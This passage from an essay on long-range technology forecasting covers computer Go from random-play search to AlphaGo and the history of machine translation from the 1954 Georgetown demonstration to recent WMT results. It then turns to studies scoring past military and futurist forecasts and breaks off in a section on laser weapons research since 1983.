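The first big change came in 2006, when programmers began to judge Go positions by playing random games. From a given position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the board is full, then counts the territory, which is easy in a finished game. If White wins 60% of several thousand such games, the position is probably good for White. The program plays more of the later games from the first moves that have done best so far, but still tries the others now and then. It gradually builds a tree of moves that is deep where they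 look promising and shallow elsewhere.

This removed the assumption that a person had to write the rules for judging a position. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, many people had long thought that fast search with little knowledge of Go could not work against experts, so programmers spent much of their effort encoding what experts knew. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had already proposed using random play in 1993, in *Monte Carlo Go*, four years before Hut's forecast, but his program was weak and few people followed up the idea.

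Progress was fast after that. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) quotes an eyewitness who wrote that most of the audience had expected a slaughter and were shocked. *Notch one more for computers* recounts how Crazy Stone, by the French programmer Rémi Coulom, beat the five-time Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida in March 2013 with a handicap of only four stones.

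Hsu had speculated that random-play methods "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best players. Alan Levinovitz quoted him in a May 2014 *Wired* article, which *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprints in part. Levinovitz had also asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, though he added that he didn't like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers believed that computers would win eventually, but many Go players were less sure.

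### Neural networks

Random games gave a noisy estimate of who was ahead, and programs still had trouble telling which moves were worth considering. Good players reject many moves because the shape "looks bad", and no one had managed to write code that made this judgment. A neural network can learn this judgment from examples. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, here the board position, into an output, and training changes the numbers until the outputs are good.

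AlphaGo used two kinds of network. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself, which let the program concentrate on a few plausible moves. The other learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo combined that estimate with the results of random games, a method Hsu had considered unpromising. Its programmers didn't have to define good shape. They also didn't have to solve McCarthy's problem of dividing the board, because AlphaGo judged every position afresh and as a whole. If it learned to treat areas separately, it did so without a programmer's help.

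In 2006, before AlphaGo, a Microsoft team in Cambridge trained a Go program on about 180,000 professional games, but it played only at the level of a modest club player. Thore Graepel, one of the researchers, suggested that Go needed human abilities such as visual recognition and spatial reasoning. He later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo.

In May 2014, a reader commenting on the blog's extract from Levinovitz's article asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Someone replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". The reader explained that he meant a specific method, but conceded that it would not match the best programs.

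In October 2015, seventeen months later, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to none without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016, when Google Research's *AlphaGo* (2016) said experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. DeepMind had an interest in stressing the surprise, but Coulom's answer shows the claim was fair for at least one leading expert.

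| Forecast | Event | Wait forecast (years) | Wait that occurred (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | A top player loses | 100 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| Myers, 2006 | A top player loses | 135, with chess methods | 9.6, with other methods | 14, ignoring his condition |
| Hsu, 2007 | A top player loses | 10 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Coulom, 2014 | A professional loses without a handicap | 10 | 1.4 | 7 |

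The choice of event matters less here than it did in chess. If "top player" means the player ranked first in the world, the date moves to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Hut's ratio falls to 5.0 and Hsu's to 1.04.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Someone who had plotted the handicaps computers needed to beat professionals might have been less surprised than Coulom. The handicap fell from nine stones in August 2008 to four in March 2013, or about 1.1 stones a year. At that rate, it would have reached zero in late 2016. The handicap was still four stones in the spring of 2014, and using that date instead gives the autumn of 2018. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui between one and three years before these projected dates, both of which were much closer than Coulom's ten years.

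The line rests on little evidence, though, because it joins single games that programs on different computers played against professionals of different strengths. The last few handicap stones may also be the hardest to remove. Lee was far stronger than Fan Hui, so AlphaGo improved too much in the five months between the two matches to fit any plausible version of the old trend.

DeepMind's greater computing power helped AlphaGo, but much less than its neural networks did. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* puts the hardware for the match against Lee at about 700 graphics processors, added to a network that already played better than about 95% of human players. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* reported tests that separate the two effects. A version of AlphaGo on a single machine, with eight graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against the best other programs, and won most of its games against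 Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone start. The large version had 176 graphics processors, 22 times as many, and beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

Most of the improvement over earlier programs therefore came from the new method, at least during play. Later programs support this. KataGo, a free program built on similar ideas, plays at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core even with almost no search, a level the older programs couldn't reach on large clusters of computers. But the networks must first be trained, which takes more computing than anyone could have afforded in the 1990s. Faster hardware did help to beat the best Go players, though hardly in the way Myers and Hsu had calculated.

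## Was machine translation as far off as its critics said?

Machine translation, like computer chess, was at first forecast to succeed within a few years. When those forecasts failed, critics argued that no foreseeable program could translate as well as a person, and in 1966 an official committee helped end most American funding. The critics were right for decades that machines could not produce translations of professional quality, but the best-known critic was wrong to conclude that they never would.

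### Sixty sentences in 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes a program with six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, with stems and endings counted separately. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and a rule chose between them by checking a code on a neighbouring entry. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

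The team had picked the sentences, just over 60, in advance. Most were about chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". About 20 covered other subjects. Reporters liked these best, but translating them relied on dictionary entries the team had written specially for them. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

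Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He estimated that scientific and technical literature might take as many as a hundred rules, according to Chemical & Engineering News (1954). The six existing rules had been fitted to 60 chosen sentences, so nobody could tell from them how many an unseen text would need. When Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

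The demonstration was more successful at attracting money. The 1956 grant came officially from the National Science Foundation, but the CIA supplied the funds. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that worldwide spending on the research rose from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958, while the number of full-time equivalent workers grew from about three to between 200 and 250.

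### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. He never expected full automation soon. In *Machine Translation* (1953), he wrote that accurate translation without human help would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or a combination of the two. By 1960 he believed he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He defined high quality as the work of an average qualified translator, including occasional mistakes.

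Bar-Hillel (1960) makes the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." The box is a toy box that a boy has been looking for. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, but a translator has to choose too, because the target language will almost certainly have different words for the two.

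Grammar doesn't settle which meaning of "pen" is intended, since both are nouns that fit the sentence, and the neighbouring words aren't enough either. Bar-Hillel compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that guesses the meaning of "pen" from the presence of "inkstand" will choose the writing tool both times, and be wrong the second time. Readers get it right because they know that a toy box is too big to go inside a writing pen but fits easily in a playpen. Macklovitch (1995) adds that a program would also need to reason from such facts, for instance that a container has to be larger than its contents.

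Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even a very long list of facts would fall short, because people know an unlimited number of things by inference. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

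He admitted that he did not know how often these sentences occurred, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they occurred at all, a translation service that promised professional quality would need a human editor. He also warned against assuming from early progress that the job was nearly done. Suppose a program finds a single translation for 16 words of a 20-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. It has cut tens of thousands of combinations to 81 (3⁴), but the remaining choices may take many times more work than all the earlier ones.

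Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that people would have to write this knowledge down, together with rules for using it. In 1953 he had mentioned that a machine might learn instead, and in 1960 he still thought that one would have to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", to translate consistently well. His argument therefore didn't rule out a learning machine that could translate, but he had no reason to think anyone could soon build one. He also thought researchers were wasting much valuable time collecting statistics about language, which later became the basis of the successful methods.

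He advised having machines produce drafts for human editors. He thought there was a serious chance that commercial centres would work this way with the computers of the next few years, but that turned out to be too optimistic.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 three government agencies that funded machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing. ALPAC (1966) found that no such translation existed for general scientific writing, and that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee accepted that nobody could rule out a sudden success, but thought one "very unlikely".

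The committee had good evidence about the systems of its day. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for human-edited machine translation. Outside contractors charged $33, and a government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts judged better. In the committee's own trial, editing the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the translators were more evenly divided than the main report suggests. Eight found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six saw little difference.

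ALPAC also asked whether the government needed machine translation at all. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. These were sound reasons not to buy a poor product, but they applied only to American officials reading Russian. The committee did not consider what businesses or the public might do with cheap translation between many languages.

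One comparison in the 1966 ALPAC report, *Languages and Machines*, was unfair. The report printed recent machine translations of a scientific text next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration. It correctly noted that the older sentences read better, but the 1954 team had built its program around them.

Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that the output of the time was useless without editing. But he told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. His forecast has proved more accurate than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's, although it gave no date.

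Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced other scientists that the field was hopeless. But several university projects had already closed, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. Nelson (1967) reported that a few American institutions, including the University of Texas and the CIA, still had projects.

### What replaced hand-written knowledge

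For two decades after ALPAC, most researchers kept writing rules. They added grammars that broke each sentence into its parts, and dictionaries that recorded which kinds of words go together. These systems could be useful on a narrow subject. From 1977 a Canadian program called Météo translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. Prószéky says in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that added linguistic knowledge failed to bring the expected improvements on general text.

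More American funding for rule-based translation would probably not have changed this. The European Community spent heavily on a rule-based project, Eurotra, in the 1980s, and it ended in 1992 without producing a system ready for everyday use.

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM replaced the rules with statistics from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which human translators had put into both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English. It was estimated from English text and is higher for fluent sentences. P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *f* would be the French version of *e*. It was estimated from the paired sentences and is higher for accurate translations. Later versions counted short phrases instead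 of single words, and Google launched its translation service with this approach in 2006. Phrase-based systems translate common expressions well, but they rarely use clues from several words away, so they could get a sentence like Bar-Hillel's right only by luck.

From about 2014, neural networks replaced the phrase counts. A network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list based on the other words in the sentence, so "pen" gets different numbers next to "ink" than next to "toddler". Training on millions of translated sentences sets how strongly words affect each other's numbers, so nobody has to specify which words matter. Google began switching to neural translation in late 2016.

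Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. Most of that text isn't translation, but predicting it well requires a lot of information about toys, furniture and what fits inside what. Training supplied the information that Bar-Hillel had thought could come only from an impossible encyclopedia. The models also fit his 1953 specification. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

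Current models translate the pen sentence correctly, but this is weak evidence because the example is famous and appears in their training text. Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles mentioned earlier, are a better test because solving them takes the same kind of knowledge and there are many of them. Programs reached 90% accuracy on a standard set in 2019.

### Is it as good as a human translator?

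In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored single sentences and found no significant difference between the system's work and a professional's. Two groups re-examined the result that year and showed that it depended on an easy test. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which tend to be simpler than original text. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Samuel Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they compared isolated sentences, but preferred the human versions when they compared whole documents. A system that translates one sentence at a time can change the name of a company halfway through an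 article, and a rater who sees only one sentence won't notice.

Later tests are harder. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a shared task in which many systems translate the same new texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes translation as "Not Solved Yet" in its subtitle. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers a test that used only texts first written in the source language, chose difficult ones where possible, and kept whole documents together. For most languages, professional translators marked the errors in each translated passage, then scored it from 0 to 100.

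Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten of the 15 language pairs that had one. The human translation was in the top group in only six. The table gives average scores for some of the pairs, but they can't be compared between pairs because the raters were different.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
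| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The human translators were professionals, but nobody checked their work as carefully as a publisher or a court would. Machine translation that is better than theirs is therefore better than ordinary paid work, which is the standard Bar-Hillel set.

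Systems did worse in languages with less text to learn from. In Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, the best system scored ten points below the human translator. The Maasai test probably failed, because the raters gave even the human translation less than 10 out of 100 and agreed with one another only weakly, so its result is weak evidence about the systems. Most languages are not in the contest, and Google Translate covered 243 of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages in 2024.

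Literary texts received the highest scores, but the English sample was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that counting errors can reward a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. Ran Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024, when they compared language models with published literary translations. Student raters who counted errors often did not prefer the published version, but raters who picked the best and worst versions usually chose it as the best. The models translated more literally than the published versions did, though the gap may have narrowed since then.

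Results from 2026 support the same conclusion as those from 2025. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy, but that different ways of judging quality rank the systems differently. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic measure to rank the 2026 entries. Human translations made from scratch came 13th on average, while machine drafts edited by people came first or second in every language pair that included them. If human raters agree, the partnership Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960 still gives the best results. Automatic rankings need caution, though, because in 2025 they put one system first in nearly every language pair, and human raters ranked it considerably lower.

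Bar-Hillel also warned, correctly, that smooth output with a few wrong sentences could mislead people more than clumsy output, because readers can't tell which sentences to doubt. The raw translations of the 1960s looked unreliable, but a modern mistranslation usually reads as well as the correct sentences around it.

### Who was right, and by what standard?

Machine translation became useful in rough form long before it reached professional quality. The US Air Force adopted a rule-based system called Systran in 1970, and in 1997 a free website, Babel Fish, began using it to translate web pages between English and several other languages. Hutchins thinks one of the poor samples ALPAC printed probably came from a forerunner of Systran.

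| Standard | When machines met it | Dostert, 1954 | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | ALPAC, 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rough translation | 1970 (Air Force) or 1997 (public) | Much too early: ratio 0.3 or 0.1 | Accepted that it had many uses | Too pessimistic by the 1970 date, defensible by the 1997 date |
| Professional quality in major languages | By 2025 | Not clearly promised | Right for some 60 years, wrong about "altogether" | Right for decades |
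| Every language | Not by late 2026 | Not promised | Not yet refuted | Not considered |

Dostert's ratios use his longer figure of five years. Bar-Hillel's "altogether" has no ratio because he forecast an endless wait. If he had said "not for fifty years", it would have been one of the best long forecasts in computing. Only his claim of impossibility was wrong, and his practical advice didn't depend on it.

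ALPAC's statement is harder to score because "no predictable prospect" describes what experts could see in 1966 and gives no date. It was sound advice about the next ten years. Many people took it to mean that machine translation had failed for good, but the committee had not said that.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 42 machine-learning researchers when AI would translate about as well as an amateur who was fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The question covered most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The researchers' median forecast was 2024.

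In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives the same survey's forecast as 2023, and that of a 2022 repeat as 2027. He judged in 2023 that AI had not yet reached this standard. Judging by the WMT results, it had by November 2025. The best systems beat professionals in Czech and Chinese and came within two points of them in Egyptian Arabic, and amateurs are easier to beat than professionals. The systems were still weaker on speech, partly because they were working from faulty automatic transcripts.

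The 2016 panel was therefore close. The ratio of its eight-year forecast to the actual wait is at least 0.85, and about 1.2 if the language models of early 2023 were already good enough. The 2022 panel made a worse forecast despite having six more years of evidence. It expected a wait of five more years, but the actual wait was little more than three at most, so its ratio is at least 1.5.

The 2016 survey also included two harder translation tasks. One was to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films, which the median respondent expected in 2026. The other, expected around 2033, was to translate a newly discovered language using a single document that also exists in a known language. Alexander counted both as unmet in 2023. Google came close to the second in 2024, when a Gemini model learned to translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than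 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But those materials included a grammar book and a word list, which the survey question did not allow. Other researchers later found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

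## How often are long-range technology forecasts right?

Chess, Go and machine translation are single cases, and people remember them partly because the forecasts were so confident. To find out what is typical, several researchers have taken batches of old forecasts and counted how many came true. For forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, the share that came true ranged from 14% to 76%. Nearly all of these researchers checked only whether the technologies that forecasters expected had arrived, and hardly anyone has counted how often a technology arrived when forecasters had said it wouldn't.

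### Ground warfare in 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020. Their five sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army planning project, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements and left out anything too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X is possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available".

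Ten senior civilian Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. This milestone comes after a first demonstration but usually before widespread deployment. They did not ask whether armies had bought the technology, since armies often wait for a war before they do. Partly true forecasts received partial credit.

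The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technology, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65, and those about weapons that fire at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. Some statements were easy, such as "multispectral sensors will be available", because a Landsat satellite had already carried one into orbit in 1972. Others were bolder, such as one predicting a combat vehicle that could follow the folds of the land without touching the ground.

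The score also depends on what counts as accurate. It is 81% if a forecast only has to be at least half right, and 89% if it only has to point to a line of research that has made progress and still gets funding. The 89% is a poor guide to timing because it includes systems that nobody had yet built. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, put the accuracy at "76% or better" across definitions.

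Only five of the 81 statements are predictions that something would not happen, and all five come from O'Hanlon. One reads "Laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms", and another is a similar prediction about electromagnetic guns, which use electric current instead of an explosive to fire a projectile. Both contradict other forecasts in the same batch. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and airborne lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and the laser forecast also appears in the magazine article. Kott and Perconti do not give scores for most individual statements, but O'Hanlon seems to have been right about the guns. His laser prediction is harder to defend, since by 2018 the US Army had shot down small drones in tests with a laser mounted on an armoured vehicle.

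Five statements are far too few to show how often such forecasts fail. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that had arrived by 2020 but that forecasters had not expected by then. They say this omission may be a "far more profound limitation" than any problem with their assessors. In a hypothetical case where forecasters expected 100 technologies by 2020 and ruled out 50 others, they would score 76% if 76 of the 100 arrived, no matter how many of the other 50 did.

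The study suits someone who decides what research to fund, because the expensive mistake in that job is expecting too much. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) gives the example of Future Combat Systems, an Army programme for a networked family of crewed and robotic vehicles that failed after years of work. Kott thinks the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the necessary technology was decades away. That forecast would have saved money. Someone worried about an enemy's new weapon is more concerned about expecting too little, and the 76% figure doesn't help with that.

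### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

An older set of forecasts shows the same gap between information technology and other fields. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but no other field did better than 50%.

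In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight panellists rated the forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" They gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and direct satellite broadcasts. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

Albright attributes the difference to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. This fits the results for chess, where a trend line did about as well as the specialists. Physical technologies may have usable trends too. Kott combined several properties of weapons, from bows to tanks, into one measure of performance, which doubled about every 15 years from the 1830s onwards. But he derived this formula from the whole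 historical record, and it has not yet been shown to predict the performance of future weapons.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that these would come true by 2000. If so, they were badly overconfident, since only about 45% came true.

Kahn and Wiener also gave a much less famous list of ten "radical possibilities", including antigravity and interstellar travel, and said they expected none of them by 2000. All ten of these long forecasts were right. The list is weak evidence about harder cases because they had chosen the most extreme ideas they could find. Ten is also a small sample: even if a quarter of such forecasts failed, about one batch of ten in eighteen would contain no failures.

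### How 76% and 14% can both be right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found much lower success rates. About 38% of forecasts succeeded when the horizon was ten years or less, but only 14% when it was longer. The study used a stricter test of timing, which allowed an error in either direction of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year.

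If a forecast made in 1995 said a technology would arrive in 2020, this rule allows an error of 30% of 25 years, or seven and a half years, so the technology has to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it arrives in 2003, the forecast fails because it was too late, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because the technology existed by 2020. If it arrives in 2025, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a failure, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a success. The 76% therefore includes an unknown number of forecasts for technologies that arrived much sooner than predicted.

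The scoring rule explains only part of the difference, because the forecasts also differed. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to another 435 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Of the forecasts for more than 20 years ahead, 36% succeeded, about the same as at shorter horizons. For technology alone the figure was 37%. Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14% doesn't cover most long forecasts.

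These results do not show that the experts did better than guessing. The experts succeeded only 17% of the time, while Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins still concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but the statistical test had only failed to show that the experts did worse. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was also not convinced by its model of a random guess.

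Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, nearly three times as often as experts' forecasts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, so the gap may reflect that study's panel and the questions it chose, as well as the forecasting method.

### Were the errors too early or too late?

Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins concluded that forecasters were as likely to overestimate a wait as to underestimate it. This conclusion covers only forecasts of events that have happened, because an error in years can't be calculated for the rest. In the 2018 study, 236 of the 423 forecasts used in the statistical analysis met that condition. The comparison leaves out the other 187, most of which presumably expected too much too soon.

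Only 19 of the experts' 58 predicted events had happened, the lowest share for any method. Those 19 came about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Looking only at them would suggest that experts are too pessimistic, but the full list suggests that they are too optimistic, because many of the events they predicted never happened.

Some technologies may also appear to have arrived early only because the forecast was misunderstood. One of the 1964 forecasts was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka, which seems to fit that description, had been in use since 1942, so Mullins assumed that the forecasters meant something else.

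### Two verdicts on the futurists

Reviews of individual futurists give equally scattered results. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. The firm used only their non-fiction and rated the difficulty of each prediction. At horizons of 30 years or more, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

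Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive because many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. He was less impressed by Heinlein's, since some of the predictions Heinlein got right were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He also conceded that there is no benchmark for a good score.

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that they all had poor records. Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others made predictions too vague to score. One of Kurzweil's admirers had claimed an accuracy of 86%, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list at 7%, which suggests that a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who does the scoring.

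Luu and Karnofsky mostly assessed different forecasters and asked different questions, though the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* presents Luu's review as a rebuttal of Karnofsky. Karnofsky asked whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and for that purpose being right half the time on hard questions is encouraging. Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust, so he also examined the forecasters' reasoning. Dixon, for instance, correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but he reasoned that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks, ignoring the tapes and larger disks already on sale.

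Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of their subject, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. But he picked these people from memory after the futurists did badly, and he admits this could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's extravagant ones. Rejecting bold claims is often a good way to be right, but a perfect score on selected bets doesn't show how often bold claims come true.

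Futurists' errors may also reveal little about the people who make long forecasts. The post *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists expect things too soon, while educated opinion in general underestimates what will become possible, though this is only its author's impression.

### The missing count

One review did ask what the forecasters had missed. In 1992 the US National Research Council completed STAR21, a study of technologies for the Army that looked mostly about 15 years ahead. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army’s STAR21*, asked senior Army scientists how it had turned out. Their full lists contain:

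| Verdict in 2008 | Topics |
|---|---|
| About right | 28 |
| Progress slower than forecast | 27 |
| Wrong | 23 |
| Progress faster than forecast | 6 |
| Missed | 22 |

Among STAR21's 84 predictions, technologies lagged behind the forecast more than four times as often as they ran ahead of it. The report's 22 omissions included the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication, handheld satellite-navigation receivers and very small drones, so a score based only on the predictions would leave out some of the most important changes of the period.

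The count of 22 omissions overstates how many new technologies STAR21 missed. Satellite navigation and small drones appeared in other parts of the report, and some of the omissions were neglected research subjects, such as control theory, rather than inventions. Leaving a technology out is also different from saying that it is decades away. STAR21 may have left out the Web because nobody considered it, or because it seemed irrelevant to an army.

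The verdicts also depend on when they were made. In 2008 the reviewers listed neural networks among both the overestimated topics and the wrong ones. Four years later, neural networks began to replace other methods of image recognition. But the reviewers also called the electromagnetic gun "still about 20 years away", and no army was known to have fielded one by late 2026.

None of these studies gives a usable base rate for long forecasts, which would require a list of technologies that experts had placed at least twenty years away and a count of those that arrived sooner. The table shows the nearest substitutes, including a set of 1981 forecasts about mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. Forecasters expected nine of the 18 scenarios not to occur by 2011. Five of the 18 forecasts proved wrong, but Kott and Perconti do not report which five.

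| Forecasts | Number | Came sooner than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's radical possibilities, 1967 | 10 | 0 |
| Mental health scenarios not expected by 2011 | 9 | 0 to 5 (0–56%) |
| Experts' dated forecasts in Mullins, mostly from 1964 | 58 | 10 to 18 (17–31%) |
| STAR21 predictions, 1992 | 84 | 6 (7%), or 26% if all 22 omissions are added |

The range for the experts is inferred from the published errors. The median of the 19 was six years early, so at least ten came early. At least one came late.

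The studies in the table do not show how often a technology that experts placed decades away arrived within five years, as the Soviet bomb did. The radical possibilities were too easy a test, the 1964 experts mostly gave dates by which they expected something to happen, and STAR21 looked less than twenty years ahead for most topics. "Sooner" in the table can also mean only a few years sooner. Together, the studies are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from a few per cent to about a third, and the mental health forecasts alone would allow a higher one.

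## How often was the error the other way?

Many experts promised a technology within a few years and then waited decades for it, and some who said "not for decades" were right. People who treat the Soviet bomb and AlphaGo as warnings tend to leave out both groups. If such cases are common, a long forecast deserves more trust than the famous failures suggest. Laser weapons are a good military example because people made both kinds of forecast about them.

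### Laser weapons since 1983

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets. Reagan said the task might not be finished before the end of the century and would take "years, probably decades".

Some of his supporters were far more hopeful. Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb exploding in space. The bomb's radiation would make thin metal rods emit narrow X-ray beams in the instant before they vaporized. In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser, that one device the size of a desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Teller's laboratory, objected that the results did not support such claims.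 The project ended in 1992 without producing a weapon.

A panel of the American Physical Society, which had access to secret data, reported in 1987 that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether beam weapons could be effective. The panel thought the leading chemical lasers needed at least a hundred times more power.

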